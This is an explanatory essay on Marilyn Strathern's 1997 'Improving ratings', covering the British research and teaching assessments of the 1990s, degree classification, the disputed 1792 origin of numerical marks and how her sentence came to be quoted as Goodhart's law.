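# Marilyn Strathern's 1997 essay "Improving ratings: audit in the British University system"

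## What is the essay, and which ratings was it about?

"Improving ratings: audit in the British University system" is an essay by the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the inspection and grading of universities. *European Review*, the journal of the Academia Europaea, published it in July 1997 (volume 5, issue 3, pages 305–321). Many people who have never read the essay know its sentence "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which is now quoted as Goodhart's law.

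Strathern, born in 1941, became known for her fieldwork among the Mount Hagen people of Papua New Guinea and later wrote on kinship and reproductive technology in Britain. She was William Wyse Professor of Social Anthropology at Cambridge from 1993 to 2008, so she was herself subject to the university inspections she wrote about. The essay began as the Founders' Memorial Lecture, titled "From improvement to enhancement", which she gave on 11 March 1997 at Girton College, Cambridge, where she had been a student. Girton began in 1869 as a college for women, and the first two works in the essay's references are histories of women at Cambridge.

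In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), Strathern discusses what Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, had three years earlier called the audit explosion, the rapid spread of checking procedures through British public life. She uses "audit" for any procedure that checks and grades an institution's performance, of which inspecting its accounts was the original case. She grants that the comparison with accounting points to something valuable, accountability. But she argues that audit changes what it checks, takes on a momentum of its own and "jeopardizes the life it audits". She adds that university auditors look less at students' education than at the arrangements an institution makes for providing it. She also argues that higher education was involved in the origins of these practices and was not merely a late target of them.

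When Strathern spoke, two national exercises were grading university departments. The Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) graded their research, and the teaching quality assessment (TQA) graded their teaching. In England, the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), which distributed public money to universities, ran both. Officials of the time used the word "audit" more narrowly than Strathern. In the government annex *Quality of Learning and Teaching*, "quality audit" means a review of how a university monitors its own standards, while "quality assessment" means the grading of teaching subject by subject. A separate council ran the quality audits on the universities' behalf. Strathern uses "audit" to cover quality audit, quality assessment and the RAE.

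### The Research Assessment Exercise

The first RAE took place in 1986 and the second in 1989, and both covered only the older universities. In 1992 the polytechnics, colleges with a more vocational tradition, gained the title of university. HEFCE ran the 1992 and 1996 rounds on behalf of all the UK funding bodies, and both rounds included the former polytechnics. This history comes from *The 1996 Research Assessment Exercise* by Elkin and Law (1997), who were members of a 1996 panel.

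The assessment rules changed from round to round. The science-policy researcher Ben Martin writes in *Research assessment in the United Kingdom and how it might be improved* that the 1986 round had 37 subject fields and four grades, and that each department submitted its five best publications. Critics soon noticed that this favoured large departments. If the quality of papers follows something like a normal curve, the best five from a department of sixty will usually beat the best five from a department of ten, even when the two departments are equally good on average. Later rounds dropped the rule. In 1992 each researcher could cite two works, and HEFCE also collected the total number of publications from each department. In 1996 it stopped counting totals and raised the allowance to four works per person, with guidance that panels should judge quality "rather than the quantity".

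In the 1996 round, each university chose which of the staff in post on 31 March to put forward. Each person could list up to four pieces of work, going back to January 1990 in the arts and humanities and to January 1992 in other subjects. Teaching material did not count as research. The department added figures for its research students and outside income, and a statement of its research plans. Times Higher Education, the weekly newspaper of British universities, counted nearly 2,900 submissions from about 190 institutions, covering about 55,000 researchers and judged by 59 specialist panels across 69 subject areas. Beside each rating, the paper printed a letter for the share of staff submitted, from A (95 per cent or more) to F (under 20 per cent), so that readers could see whether the grade covered the whole department or only part of it.

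One institution had gone to court over its 1992 rating. It lost, but the court criticised the funding council's procedures, and in 1996 every panel had to publish its criteria before departments wrote their submissions. Elkin and Law describe how their own panel, for library and information management, assessed 23 submissions. At least two of its seven members went through each submission in detail and tried to read everything it cited, though some items existed only as lecture overheads or manuscripts. The panel sorted departments into rough groups, spent the summer reading further, and decided the grades at a two-day meeting. Panels in big subjects could hardly do the same. John Sutherland, an academic who reviewed the official circulars for the London Review of Books in November 1994, expected up to 1,200 submissions in a subject such as English or history, and predicted that panels there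 would judge work by publishers' prestige and half-remembered reviews.

Each department received one of seven grades, based on the share of its sub-areas that reached a national or an international standard. HEFCE then converted the grade into a weight in its funding formula.

| Grade | Standard reached | Funding weight, 1997–98 |
|---|---|---|
| 5* | International in most sub-areas, national in the rest | 4.05 |
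| 5 | International in some, national in nearly all the rest | 3.375 |
| 4 | National in nearly all, perhaps with some international work | 2.25 |
| 3a | National in a substantial majority, or a mix of international and national work making up a majority | 1.5 |
| 3b | National in a majority | 1 |
| 2 | National in up to half | 0 |
| 1 | National in none or almost none | 0 |

The weights rise in steps of 50 per cent from 3b to 5, as Martin explains, with a further 20 per cent for the star. (Elkin and Law give 2.4 for grade 4, which breaks the series and looks like a misprint for 2.25.) The formula multiplied the weight by the number of eligible research staff and by an allowance for the cost of the subject. Before the cost allowance, a department with twenty eligible researchers counted for 45 funding units at grade 4, 67.5 at grade 5 and none at grade 2. The 1992 scale was less steep. A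 department with a 2 still earned one unit per researcher, and the top grade was worth twice a 3, compared with about four times a 3b after 1996.

This formula allocated £684 million of the £704 million in research money for 1997–98. HEFCE waited for the ratings before making its funding decisions so that panels would grade without knowing how much money each rating would bring, although the Scottish funding council had already announced that it would give nothing for a 2. HEFCE announced the allocations on 28 February 1997, eleven days before Strathern gave her lecture. Each university received a single block grant and could divide it among departments according to its own priorities, whatever their ratings (HEFCE 1998).

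### The teaching quality assessment

The Further and Higher Education Act 1992 made HEFCE responsible for assessing the quality of the education it paid for. The assessments began in 1993, not in 1994 as Martin says. HEFCE issued Circular 3/93, on the method, in March that year, and the National Archives' *Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE)* lists assessment reports from 1993 onwards. In March 1994 a minister referred to an evaluation of the scheme's "first full year of operation" in a written answer (Hansard, 1994). Wales and Scotland had their own arrangements.

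Under the first version of the scheme, a department first wrote a self-assessment that proposed its own rating. According to The Independent, two assessors reviewed this document and could change the rating if they thought it wrong. In December 1993 Lord Annan held up the assessors' handbook in the House of Lords and described its 63 pages, with eleven criteria for assessors to use and six more for universities to satisfy (Hansard, 1993). A department had to send three copies of its self-assessment, along with five statistical indicators.

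HEFCE did not at first send assessors to every department. Where it did, four or five academics with a few days' training spent three days in the department during term, after several months' notice. They judged the department against its own declared aims, so a traditional course and an experimental one could both get a good rating. They rated it excellent, satisfactory or unsatisfactory. By February 1995 HEFCE had received about 1,000 self-assessments, had completed or arranged about 500 visits and had published about 300 reports.

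In April 1995 the scheme changed. From then on assessors visited every department, and in place of the single verdict they gave a mark from 1 to 4 on each of six aspects, which Times Higher Education's *Yellow cards in action* (1994) listed:

- how the department designed and organised its courses, and what they contained
- how it taught its students and tested them
- how far students progressed and what they achieved
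- the help and advice they received
- the resources they had for learning
- the department's own arrangements for checking and improving quality

HEFCE approved a department if none of its six marks was a 1. The total out of 24 did not decide whether it passed. A department with six 2s would pass with 12 points, while one with five 4s and a 1 would fail with 21. Graeme Davies, HEFCE's chief executive, liked numerical marks partly because they matched the research exercise. The new marks were in use by November 1995, when Times Higher Education's *Assessed live up to their own expectations* reported the first batch.

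Good marks for teaching brought no money directly. Early on, the press had expected financial rewards and penalties, but at the end of 1995 HEFCE was still only asking universities whether it should build a premium for good teaching into its funding formula, according to Times Higher Education's *Quality teaching premium proposal* (1995). Only the lowest mark, a 1, could directly affect funding. A department that received it got what officials called a yellow card and a second visit within twelve months, and if it failed again HEFCE could withdraw some or all of its funding. Martin adds that a high score might bring in money indirectly by attracting more students and their fees.

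The Quality Assurance Agency was founded in April 1997, the month after Strathern's lecture, to combine the assessment of teaching with the separate review of universities' internal systems. It took over HEFCE's assessment work that October.

### Degree classes

In the passage with the famous sentence, Strathern takes her example from an older kind of grading in British universities, the classes given to honours degrees. Examiners usually give a first for an average of 70 per cent or more; an upper second, or 2.1 (said "two-one"), for 60 to 69; a lower second, or 2.2, for 50 to 59; and a third for 40 to 49. Most students get a 2.1 or a 2.2, and many employers and postgraduate courses ask for a 2.1, so the line between the two matters a good deal to students.

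A university awards a degree class to an individual student, using its own examiners with oversight from outside examiners. Panels or visiting teams from outside the university decided the national RAE and TQA ratings, which applied to whole departments.

### The official case for assessment

The argument for grading research grew out of a wish to distribute research money selectively. Tapper and Salter (2002), in *The Politics of Governance in Higher Education*, find official calls for this in 1965 and 1967, and count the Merrison Report of 1982 as a key stage. A joint committee of the University Grants Committee, which then funded the universities, and the advisory board for the research councils produced that report. Its members found that laboratories and equipment had deteriorated, and concluded that the remedy was to concentrate research money where it would do most good. Scientists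 were therefore asking for selective funding well before ministers made it a central policy. Margaret Thatcher's government meanwhile cut the universities' grant sharply, and it was open to question whether the state got value for money from a system that paid every academic as a researcher. The Grants Committee responded in a 1985 circular with a plan to move research money towards "work of special strength and promise". To do that it had to know where such work was being done, and the first RAE followed a year later.

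Ministers were still giving much the same reason ten years later. In June 1995 one said in a Commons answer that the government and HEFCE were committed to selectivity (Hansard, 1995). In April 1996 Eric Forth, another minister, said that competition for research funds and their selective allocation remained the best way of "ensuring the most effective use of public money" (Hansard, 1996).

HEFCE's two declared aims for teaching were to enhance the quality of education and to give the public better information about it. "Enhancement" was already an official word when Strathern put it in the title of her lecture. The fullest defence of the teaching assessments came from David Watson, director of the University of Brighton and chairman of HEFCE's quality assessment committee, in Times Higher Education's *DIY assessment for beginners* (1995). He thought universities had begun to examine their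 own teaching more seriously, and that something had been done in the few cases where students were plainly getting a bad deal. He also insisted that the universities had largely got the scheme they asked for. Of the 118 institutions that replied to a consultation in 1994, 79 per cent wanted visits to every department and 94 per cent wanted a common set of aspects to be assessed. The assessors were fellow academics, and departments were judged against aims they had set themselves.

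Sutherland made fun of much of the machinery but thought that inspection had, on the whole, done good. He wrote that under the old arrangement the state gave universities a large sum and trusted them to use it well, and that they had gone easy on the minority who did little in return. Watson made the point more politely, saying that self-regulation may feel effective to insiders but that outsiders "are difficult to convince in hard cases". He wanted universities to remember that outsiders were paying.

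## Where does the famous sentence stand, and whose is it?

Strathern begins with history rather than with the RAE or the TQA. Her first pages go back to the 1860s and Emily Davies, the campaigner who founded Girton, and then to the eighteenth century, when Cambridge began to examine its students in writing. The famous sentence comes in the middle of this history. Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* places it on page 308, the fourth of the essay's seventeen pages.

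### From Emily Davies to 1792

Davies wanted girls to sit the Cambridge Local Examinations, which the university ran for schools. For the first five years only boys could enter, according to Cambridge Assessment's *Extracts from Examining the World*. In 1863 Cambridge decided to let girls in "unofficially", and the results were poor. In a letter to Robert Potts of 12 March 1864, Davies reported that only 33 girls had passed and that most of the failures were in mathematics. She feared that people at Cambridge would try to lower the standard for girls, which she thought neither necessary nor desirable. She was also collecting signatures for a petition, but some schoolmistresses were holding back for fear that parents would disapprove. Her pamphlet *University Examinations for girls*, probably printed in 1866, reported that Cambridge had accepted a scheme for examining girls and that the examination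 of 1865 had been a success.

A pass was valuable to Davies because it meant the same for a girl as for a boy, so an easier exam paper for girls would not have helped her. The essay, best known for a complaint about measurement, therefore starts with people who gained from a common measure. Strathern was speaking at the college that grew out of their campaign.

Written examinations were themselves fairly new. In the sixteenth century, English universities examined students aloud, in public and in Latin. The historian Christopher Stray described the move from oral to written exams in a 2001 article, which Dave Cormier draws on in a blog post about the history of grading. Cambridge adopted written papers before Oxford, largely because Newtonian mathematics dominated its curriculum. Oxford began to follow in the nineteenth century but kept some oral testing into the twentieth. Stray also points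 to rising student numbers, the politics of the two universities, and a shift in the later eighteenth century from judging the social and moral character of a group to judging what each individual knew.

In Strathern's account this development culminated in 1792, when someone at Cambridge proposed giving every answer a numerical mark. This would let examiners add up the marks and list all the candidates in order, starting with "Number One", instead of sorting them into a few broad bands by general impression. Strathern says that the formal testing of what people can do came together with numbers and writing at this point. Writing mattered because it left a record that anyone could reopen years later, such as a script or a list of marks, which isn't possible with a spoken answer.

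Strathern writes, "With measurement came a new morality of attainment", and Unintended Consequences later took the title of its blog post *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* from this sentence. She reasons that once people can measure a performance, they can set a target for it, and others can aim at it. A student who only has to satisfy the examiners can stop there, but one with a mark of 64 can always be told that 70 was possible, and the gap starts to look like a fault.

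### How good is the evidence for 1792?

Strathern relied for this history on Keith Hoskin, a historian of education and accounting, and lists his 1996 chapter in her references. Hoskin had been writing about the Cambridge marks since 1979, when he called them "perhaps the major step towards a mathematised model of reality".

Stray looked into where the story came from, and the passage that Cormier quotes from him gives it little support. Hoskin relied on a short history of engineering at Cambridge, published in 1967 by T. J. N. Hilken, then secretary to the engineering faculty. According to Hilken, William Farish introduced marks for individual questions in 1792, when he was moderator, one of the officials who ran the examination. Only one of Hilken's sources on Farish mentions marks, an 1837 obituary that credits him with the system of classifying degree candidates "according to the number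 of marks obtained at their examination". That sentence gives no date and doesn't mention marking individual questions, and its author was writing 45 years after the supposed event.

Cormier found that the critic Neil Postman repeated the story in 1992 as the first case of anyone grading students' papers. A later writer, Hartmann, added that Farish graded papers to get through more students and make more money, a motive Postman does not mention.

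Cormier thinks that 1792 is close enough to the time when such marking began, and it is accurate enough for most of Strathern's argument. She needs numerical marks to have arrived at Cambridge at about then, and it matters little who introduced them. The date matters more for Hoskin's claim, because he treats the first British expression of the idea of accountability as a consequence of numerical marking and dates it to around 1800, only eight years later. If regular marking began a decade or two later than Hilken believed, the idea of accountability was expressed before the marking that is supposed to have led to it.

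### The sentence and the 2.1

Strathern writes "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" just after describing the new morality of attainment. She then turns immediately to the 2.1. The more people come to expect a 2.1, she says, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances", meaning that it becomes less useful for telling better performances from worse ones. The pressure in this example comes from the expectation that a student will get a 2.1, not from an inspector or a funding formula.

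Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that 45 per cent of students get a 2.1 or better, and an employer picks two applicants at random. The 2.1 line separates them if the first is above it and the second below, or the other way round. If *p* is the share of students above the line, the chance of this is 2*p*(1 − *p*):

- with 45 per cent above the line, 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495, or 49.5 per cent
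- with 90 per cent above the line, 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18, or 18 per cent

A single line can separate two applicants at most 50 per cent of the time, so when 45 per cent of students get a 2.1 or better, the 2.1 is about as useful for telling them apart as it could be. When 90 per cent do, it fails to separate the two applicants more than four times in five. It still helps identify the weakest students, since one who misses it is now in the bottom tenth of the year rather than the bottom 55 per cent. But it gives very little help to an employer looking for the strongest applicants.

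Suppose 45 students in a hundred average 60 or more, enough for a 2.1, and another 45 average between 52 and 59. If teaching then improves and every average rises by eight marks, 90 students get a 2.1. A student who would have had 57 now has 65, and one who would have had 61 has 69, so both get a 2.1 although they are still four marks apart. The results would look the same if the students had learned nothing extra and the examiners had become eight marks more generous. A fall in discrimination between students therefore doesn't prove that anyone has gamed the system or that standards have dropped. To find that out, somebody would have to compare the students' work.

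Many later readers take the sentence to be about cheating, or something close to it. Hood and Piotrowska, who study public spending, explain Goodhart effects at least partly by incentives, because once a number matters, the people who report it have a reason to report it creatively. They note that the word "gaming" is not in Goodhart's original formulation and that it entered or re-entered use in this field in the early 2000s. Their favourite illustration is a Soviet cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, of a factory that meets a target set in tons by making one gigantic nail. They also point out that when an incentive is added to an existing measure, figures from before and after may no longer be comparable, because any change in them mixes a real change with a change in reporting. That is a serious problem for anyone comparing the 2.1s of two decades. But Strathern's example works even if every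 student and examiner is honest.

Whether a measure is still "good" also depends on what one wants it for. If students really did improve, a 2.1 is still a good sign that someone has reached a certain standard, but it has lost the power to rank. The numerical marks in Strathern's history, with their "Number One", were meant to rank students, so it makes sense that she judges the 2.1 by how well it distinguishes between them. Davies cared more about the standard, and a rise in the pass rate would have pleased her.

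### From targets to accountability

People who quote the sentence usually stop there, but Strathern goes on to explain why people keep setting targets even though a target spoils the measure. Targets that seem measurable become "enticing tools for improvement" because numbers make improvement look simple. If 45 per cent of a department's students get a 2.1 one year and 50 per cent the next, that counts as improvement, and everyone can see how much. This linking of improvement to what she calls "commensurable increase", meaning more of something in the same units, spread well beyond examinations.

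In the process, she says, "is" and "ought" run together. The 45 per cent was a fact about what students did, but once it is the baseline for a target, it is also part of a judgement about what they and their teachers should do. Strathern reports Hoskin's view that this confusion combined with written, numerical assessment to produce accountability. By this he means having to answer for a measured result against a target, which differs from a tutor's responsibility to teach her students well whether or not anyone is counting. The phrase "the awful idea of accountability", which Hoskin took for his title, dates from about 1800, when "awful" could still mean awe-inspiring.

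This is a large claim to rest on one university's examinations. Stewards and tax collectors were answerable for money long before 1792. Hoskin can only mean that examinations extended this accountability to how well people perform, and even that would need evidence from outside Cambridge.

The history matters to Strathern because universities had helped to invent the methods that inspectors were now applying to them. She argues that the examination has come back and, in the passages that Unintended Consequences quotes, says that the institutions themselves are now sitting it. She sees this most directly in the TQA, but also in the RAE. The RAE rated finished research, but good research was supposed to come from a good "research culture", so the quality of the work became confused with that of the department. She adds "1792 all over again!" after comparing this to giving candidates marks for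 bringing their pencils, or taking marks off because the examination room is stuffy.

She made the point more bluntly in 2000, writing that the auditors are "ourselves", a line quoted in *I wanted to be an academic, not a 'creative'*. This was literally true of the RAE panels and the TQA assessors, which makes it hard to claim that accountants imposed audit on innocent scholars. But academics who sat on panels had not necessarily chosen the system, and having helped to invent a method is no reason to accept every use of it. The likeness between the marks of 1792 and the ratings of 1996 also does not prove that one descends from the other. Michael Power's account of the audit explosion starts from financial auditing, and both origins may be real. The likeness does explain why academics found the ratings so easy to understand and to care about, since they had been grading people and being graded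 for most of their lives.

### Goodhart, Hoskin and Strathern

Strathern attributes the idea to others. Right after the 2.1 example, she says that Hoskin calls it "Goodhart's law", after Goodhart's observation about monetary control. Goodhart's, Hoskin's and Strathern's versions differ more than one would expect from the shared name.

| Writer | Wording | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart (1975) | "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes" | A relationship between two quantities breaks down |
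| Hoskin (1996) | "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" | The measure becomes bad |
| Strathern (1997) | "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" | The measure stops being good |

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, writing about the money supply. (Hood and Piotrowska quote him as saying "start to collapse", where most people have "tend to collapse".) Suppose that for years prices have risen soon after a rise in a certain kind of bank deposit. The central bank tries to hold down prices by limiting those deposits. Banks then offer their customers a slightly different account that the limit does not cover. The deposits stay within the limit, but lending carries on and prices no longer follow the deposits as they did. Michael McIntyre (2000) quotes the explanation in *Pears Cyclopaedia*, a popular reference book, that financial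 institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets".

Hoskin extended Goodhart's idea beyond banking by replacing the statistical relationship with a "measure" and the control with a "target", which made the law apply to schools, hospitals and anything else that people count. He also gave it a history, calling it the "inevitable corollary" of accountability. Strathern kept his two key words but wrote a more balanced sentence. Hers is also slightly milder, since a measure can stop being good without becoming bad, as the 2.1 did in the example above. So Hoskin, who credited Goodhart, generalized the idea to measures and targets, and Strathern wrote the well-known wording.

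The famous sentence leaves out Goodhart's "tend to". Noah Smith, an economics writer quoted in Unintended Consequences, thinks even Goodhart's version is obviously false. Places where more people washed their hands had less infectious disease, and the relationship held after governments pushed food workers to wash their hands. Smith is right about this case, because hand washing prevents disease. But the measure of hand washing could still become less reliable. The share of cooks who wash their hands would remain a decent measure if inspectors watched the sinks, but would be a much worse one if the cooks filled in their own forms. The famous sentence describes something that happens often but not always, so it is more useful as a warning than as a law.

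The American psychologist Donald Campbell had been making a similar point since 1969, before Goodhart made his. Campbell's law, in its usual form, is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it will face and the more it will distort whatever it was supposed to monitor. This is closer to Strathern's worry about universities than Goodhart's remark about money is. If Hoskin had cited Campbell instead, her sentence might well be known by a different name.

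### How the sentence spread

In 2000, Michael McIntyre, an applied mathematician at Strathern's own university, Cambridge, put up a web page about Goodhart's law. He wrote that Strathern, following Hoskin, had restated the law "more succinctly and more generally", and he gave full references to both. He compared the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because measuring a system usually disturbs it. The comparison does not fit the 2.1 grade very well, because there the trouble comes from people wanting the grade rather than from the marking itself.

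McIntyre's longer essay of the same year, *Audit, Education, and Goodhart's Law*, already quoted the sentence without attributing it to Strathern. He ranked it second for brevity, behind "What's counted counts", which he had heard in a BBC radio discussion in November 1999. Instead of examinations, his examples were now the threatened closure of Summerhill School and patent examiners who judged their own work by how many patents they approved. He thanked Strathern at the end for "some socioanthropological perspectives", but someone who read only that essay would have learned that the sentence was Goodhart's law and had no reason to connect it with her.

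By 2018, artificial intelligence researchers had taken up the law. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which pursuing a measure can go wrong, which Unintended Consequences summarises. Selecting for a high score also selects for luck; a relationship that holds in the normal range may fail at the extremes; raising the score may do nothing for the goal; and other people may exploit the measure for their own ends. None of these fits the 2.1 well, since it can stop distinguishing between students while still accurately recording what they have learned.

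Some writers quote Goodhart first and then add Strathern's sentence as the snappier version. *That Which Is Measured Improves*, from the Khazanah Research Institute, does this. Hood and Piotrowska are more careful and include Hoskin. Unintended Consequences covers more of the essay than most, and quotes the lines about 1792 and about inspecting institutions. But its quotation omits the words "a 2.1" from the sentence after the famous one, and also omits the line that credits Hoskin.

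## How does Strathern say ratings change what academics do?

After the history, Strathern turns to the universities of her own day. In a passage that Unintended Consequences quotes, she says that inspectors now examine "not the candidates' performance but the provision that is made" for getting them that far. Provision is everything a university arranges to help students learn, such as courses, lectures, libraries, marking schemes and rules for appeals. Students can still learn very little in a department where all of this is in order, or learn a great deal from one good tutor in a badly run department.

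In her abstract, Strathern says that British universities face national scrutiny of their teaching, research and administrative competence. The Cambridge examiners of 1792 wanted to know who was best at mathematics and had no interest in administrative competence, so a candidate from a badly run college could still come first.

### Why inspectors look at provision

Strathern took part of her explanation from Power's pamphlet *The Audit Explosion*, which the think tank Demos published in 1994. Power starts with how accountants audit a large company. They can't look at every payment, so they look at the company's own system for catching mistakes. One clerk might approve invoices while another pays them, and a manager might compare the ledger with the bank statement each month. The auditors check that they do this and test a sample of payments. If they find no problems, they trust the rest.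 Power calls this checking of the company's own checks "the control of control".

Power argues that this method spread to hospitals, schools and universities, and that it changes the organisations under inspection. Auditors can only check a system that leaves records, so an organisation that used to rely on staff who knew and trusted each other has to introduce written aims, signed forms and committees that keep minutes before anyone can audit it. Outsiders can then learn from a favourable report that the system works, but not whether the patients got better or the students learned anything.

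Power applied the argument to universities in a short essay for Times Higher Education, written around the time of the 1996 RAE. His colleague Paul Preston, a historian at the London School of Economics, would spend the summer on RAE paperwork "instead of doing the research for which he is so well known". Power complained of "rituals of compliance" and of "documentary surfaces" that let institutions tell stories about their own excellence. He thought everyone knew about the games, but nobody could risk giving them up because the results often had real economic consequences. He was about to become head of his department and wondered whether he would have the courage to say "enough".

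He conceded that there were bad teachers and real waste, and he warned against imagining a golden age of trust. He objected to the amount of checking, and that nobody had worked out what it cost or whether services got better. He is less convincing when he says the checking arose because British society had lost confidence in itself and needed reassuring stories. That would be very hard to test, and the official reason, a shortage of public money, explains much of the same checking without it.

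### Teaching

The TQA fits Power's description well. Strathern says that it scrutinised "the procedures the institution has in place for teaching and examining". Assessors did look at an outcome of teaching, she adds, but they looked for it in how the department organised and practised its teaching rather than in what the students knew. The official vocabulary bears her out, since the six marks were for "aspects of provision", as Times Higher Education reported. Strathern's references include an article by A. Glasner on HEFCE's review of "anthropology provision", so she had her own subject's experience to draw on. (The list dates this article to 1966, which must be a misprint for 1996, because HEFCE did not exist until 1992.)

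Her contrast is slightly overstated, since one of the six aspects was students' progress and achievement. But the most obvious evidence of achievement was degree results, and a department might award many 2.1s because of good teaching, able students or generous examiners.

In an invented example, one tutor spends twenty minutes discussing each essay with the student who wrote it, while another returns each essay with a completed feedback form. The students may learn more from the conversation, but only the forms leave a record that a visiting assessor can read, so a cautious head of department will ask both tutors to use them. This can help some students, because a third tutor who used to return essays with only a mark now has to write some comments, but it leaves the first tutor less time to talk with students.

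### Research

The RAE was different because its panels graded finished work, as Strathern acknowledges. Her joke about the pencils was aimed at the credit that panels also gave the whole department for its "research culture".

This gives the department a stake in each academic's book. A historian who spends nine years on a book has always run the risk that it will turn out badly. Under the RAE, her colleagues share that risk, and if the book comes out just after the deadline, the department has one item fewer to submit. They have a reason to ask how it is going, and perhaps to suggest a couple of articles in the meantime. The department also has to describe its research plans, which is easier for a group with a common project than for six people working separately on different subjects.

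John Gall made fun of this kind of document in his book *Systemantics*, which Unintended Consequences also quotes. His fictional scientist, Trillium, studies plants because he likes them, but he has to send his head of department a statement of his goals and objectives, in triplicate, by Monday. He can't say that he just likes plants. The goals have to be "crisply stated" and lead somewhere important, and they should make the department look good. Once he has written the statement, he has to either do the research he described or explain later why he didn't.

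Some people welcomed this pressure. *RAE needs changing, but not replacing*, published in Times Higher Education in 1997, two months after Strathern's lecture, said that the exercise gave senior managers "a lever for internal review and change". A manager who wanted to reorganise a weak department could now point to its grade. Strathern also believed that ratings changed how universities ran themselves, but she disagreed with the article about whether these managers would make the research better.

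### From improvement to enhancement

One interpretation of the title "Improving ratings", which fits what Strathern says about targets and measurable increase, relies on a difference between improvement and enhancement. People usually improve something that has a fault, and they finish when the fault is fixed, as when a farmer drains a wet field. Enhancement adds to something that may already be good, so no one can say when it is finished.

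The TQA gave one of its six marks for a department's own arrangements for checking and improving quality, so even a department whose teaching nobody could fault had to show how it planned to get better.

Money had a similar effect in the RAE. Suppose ten departments, each with twenty researchers and a grade 4, share a fixed sum. Under the 1997–98 weights, each department counts for 45 of the 450 units, so each gets 10 per cent of the money. Nine of them then rise to a 5 and count for 67.5 units each. The total is now 652.5 units, so the department that kept its 4 gets 6.9 per cent. It has lost almost a third of its money although its research is as good as before. If it also rises to a 5, every department gets 10 per cent again, the same amount as when they all had a 4.

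A minister might reply that the exercise was meant to do this, since the public now gets better research for the same money. *RAE needs changing, but not replacing* says the previous government must have liked the RAE because grades went up "without extra expenditure". If the research really improved, the public gained, though departments lost some peace of mind. The constant push for higher grades is a waste only if grades rise faster than the quality of the work.

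The anthropologist Eeva Berglund, who left her lectureship at Goldsmiths College in London in 2002, described working under constant assessment in *I wanted to be an academic, not a 'creative'*. She writes that talk turned to the next RAE, seven years away, as soon as the 2001 one was over. She kept records of how she spent her time, sat through departmental discussions about how to respond to each new demand, and came to fear that her efforts "would never be good enough". When she told a colleague she was getting married, the colleague was surprised that anyone had time for a wedding.

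### "A life of its own"

In her abstract, Strathern says that audit "does more than monitor" and has "a life of its own", and that assessment practices have a "runaway character". The last two phrases are figurative, but a procedure can grow without anyone intending it to, and the feedback forms show how.

HEFCE announces that assessors will look at how departments give students feedback. Departments want a good mark, so they introduce feedback forms, which assessors can see and count. After a few years most departments have forms, and assessors begin to treat them as normal practice. A department that still relies on conversation now looks careless. Having forms also no longer separates a good department from an ordinary one, just as the 2.1 stopped separating students, so assessors start to ask what departments do with the forms. Departments set up committees to review them and keep minutes,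 which the next assessors can read. Nobody in this story wanted a committee, but each person responded sensibly to what the others had done.

Strathern made part of this argument in public about a fortnight after the lecture. A group she calls "Nelson et al" had proposed in The Times Higher Education Supplement that universities publish "useful indicators" to help the public follow the progress of teaching and research. In her reply of 28 March, *Missing the target*, Strathern (1997) called their remarks "naive in the extreme" and said they had missed "the simple point that such procedures themselves generate activities". She argued that universities would pour resources into performing to the targets, and that those resources would go to administrators with an organisation to manage. She saw no connection between better information about management targets and better decisions about teaching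 and research.

The letter is useful because it is much blunter than the abstract. Its first point is hard to dispute, since whoever collects the figures could have been doing something else. But she was predicting the effects of a scheme that did not yet exist, and she didn't estimate how much time it would take. Letting the public know what universities do would be worth a few hours a year for each department, but not a month.

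Strathern's last point in the letter goes too far if she meant it to cover the RAE as well. HEFCE had just used the ratings to decide where several hundred million pounds should go. Even if it decided badly, it would have decided differently without the ratings, and quite possibly on worse grounds, such as a university's age or reputation. Strathern does not name the RAE or the TQA, but she probably has them in mind when she says that Nelson and the others were "out of touch with recent events in this country".

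The runaway story also has a gap, because somebody could decide to stop at every stage. HEFCE could tell assessors to ignore forms and talk to students. Berglund reports on the anthropologist Danny Miller's study of local government, where inspectors promised the best councils "a light auditing touch in the future", while failing councils could expect heavier audits. Audit can therefore shrink when the people in charge want it to, and Strathern's argument explains why it tends to grow if they leave it alone.

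### How academics come to inspect themselves

Assessors and funding formulas put pressure on academics from outside. Strathern also cites *Governing the Soul* (1990) by the sociologist Nikolas Rose, who argued that modern governments rarely need to force people to behave in a certain way. In his account, psychologists, teachers and managers give people ways to measure and describe themselves, and people then use these, often willingly, to work on themselves. The TQA came close to an official version of this, because it began with a department's assessment of itself.

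Berglund cites Strathern's essay when she says that audit can combine with habits of self-discipline and self-scrutiny "to crippling effect". Academics are prone to this because they have spent years looking for weak points in their own arguments. Many will take a low rating as revealing something about themselves, whereas a factory worker who misses a quota may just think the quota is unreasonable. However, "crippling" is Berglund's own judgment, and Rose's argument could equally explain why some academics found inspection helpful.

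Other works in the reference list suggest where Strathern found the rest of her materials. Rolland Munro, who co-edited the book that contains Hoskin's chapter, supplied an unpublished manuscript, "The cultural performance of control". Cris Shore and Susan Wright had just edited a book that treated government policy as something anthropologists could study, as they study ritual or kinship. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck had written about modern societies that have to deal with problems created by their own success, and his work may be where the word "runaway" comes from. Strathern also cites a 1992 issue of the *Cambridge University Reporter*, the university's official journal, and a copy of *The Guardian* from November 1996.

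### What kind of evidence is this?

Strathern studied audit much as she had worked in Papua New Guinea, but among her own colleagues. She took part in their life, noticed which words they used, and asked why they found certain things obvious. She also drew on their documents and some history. This is a good way to find out how a rating comes to matter to people who privately think it silly, or how an official word like "enhancement" gets into ordinary conversation. A survey of how many hours academics spent on the TQA would miss most of that.

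Strathern's observations can't show how common these changes were. She was a professor at Cambridge, which had more money and more famous researchers than almost any other university in the country. The same paperwork might be a much heavier burden for a department of six at a former polytechnic, or the ratings might be the first time anyone outside had taken an interest in its research. Her observations also can't show what would have happened without ratings. Universities were short of money in these years for other reasons, and academics might have felt hurried and watched even if nobody had graded them. To separate the effects of ratings from other pressures, someone would need to compare similar departments with and without ratings, or records of how academics spent their time before and after 1986.

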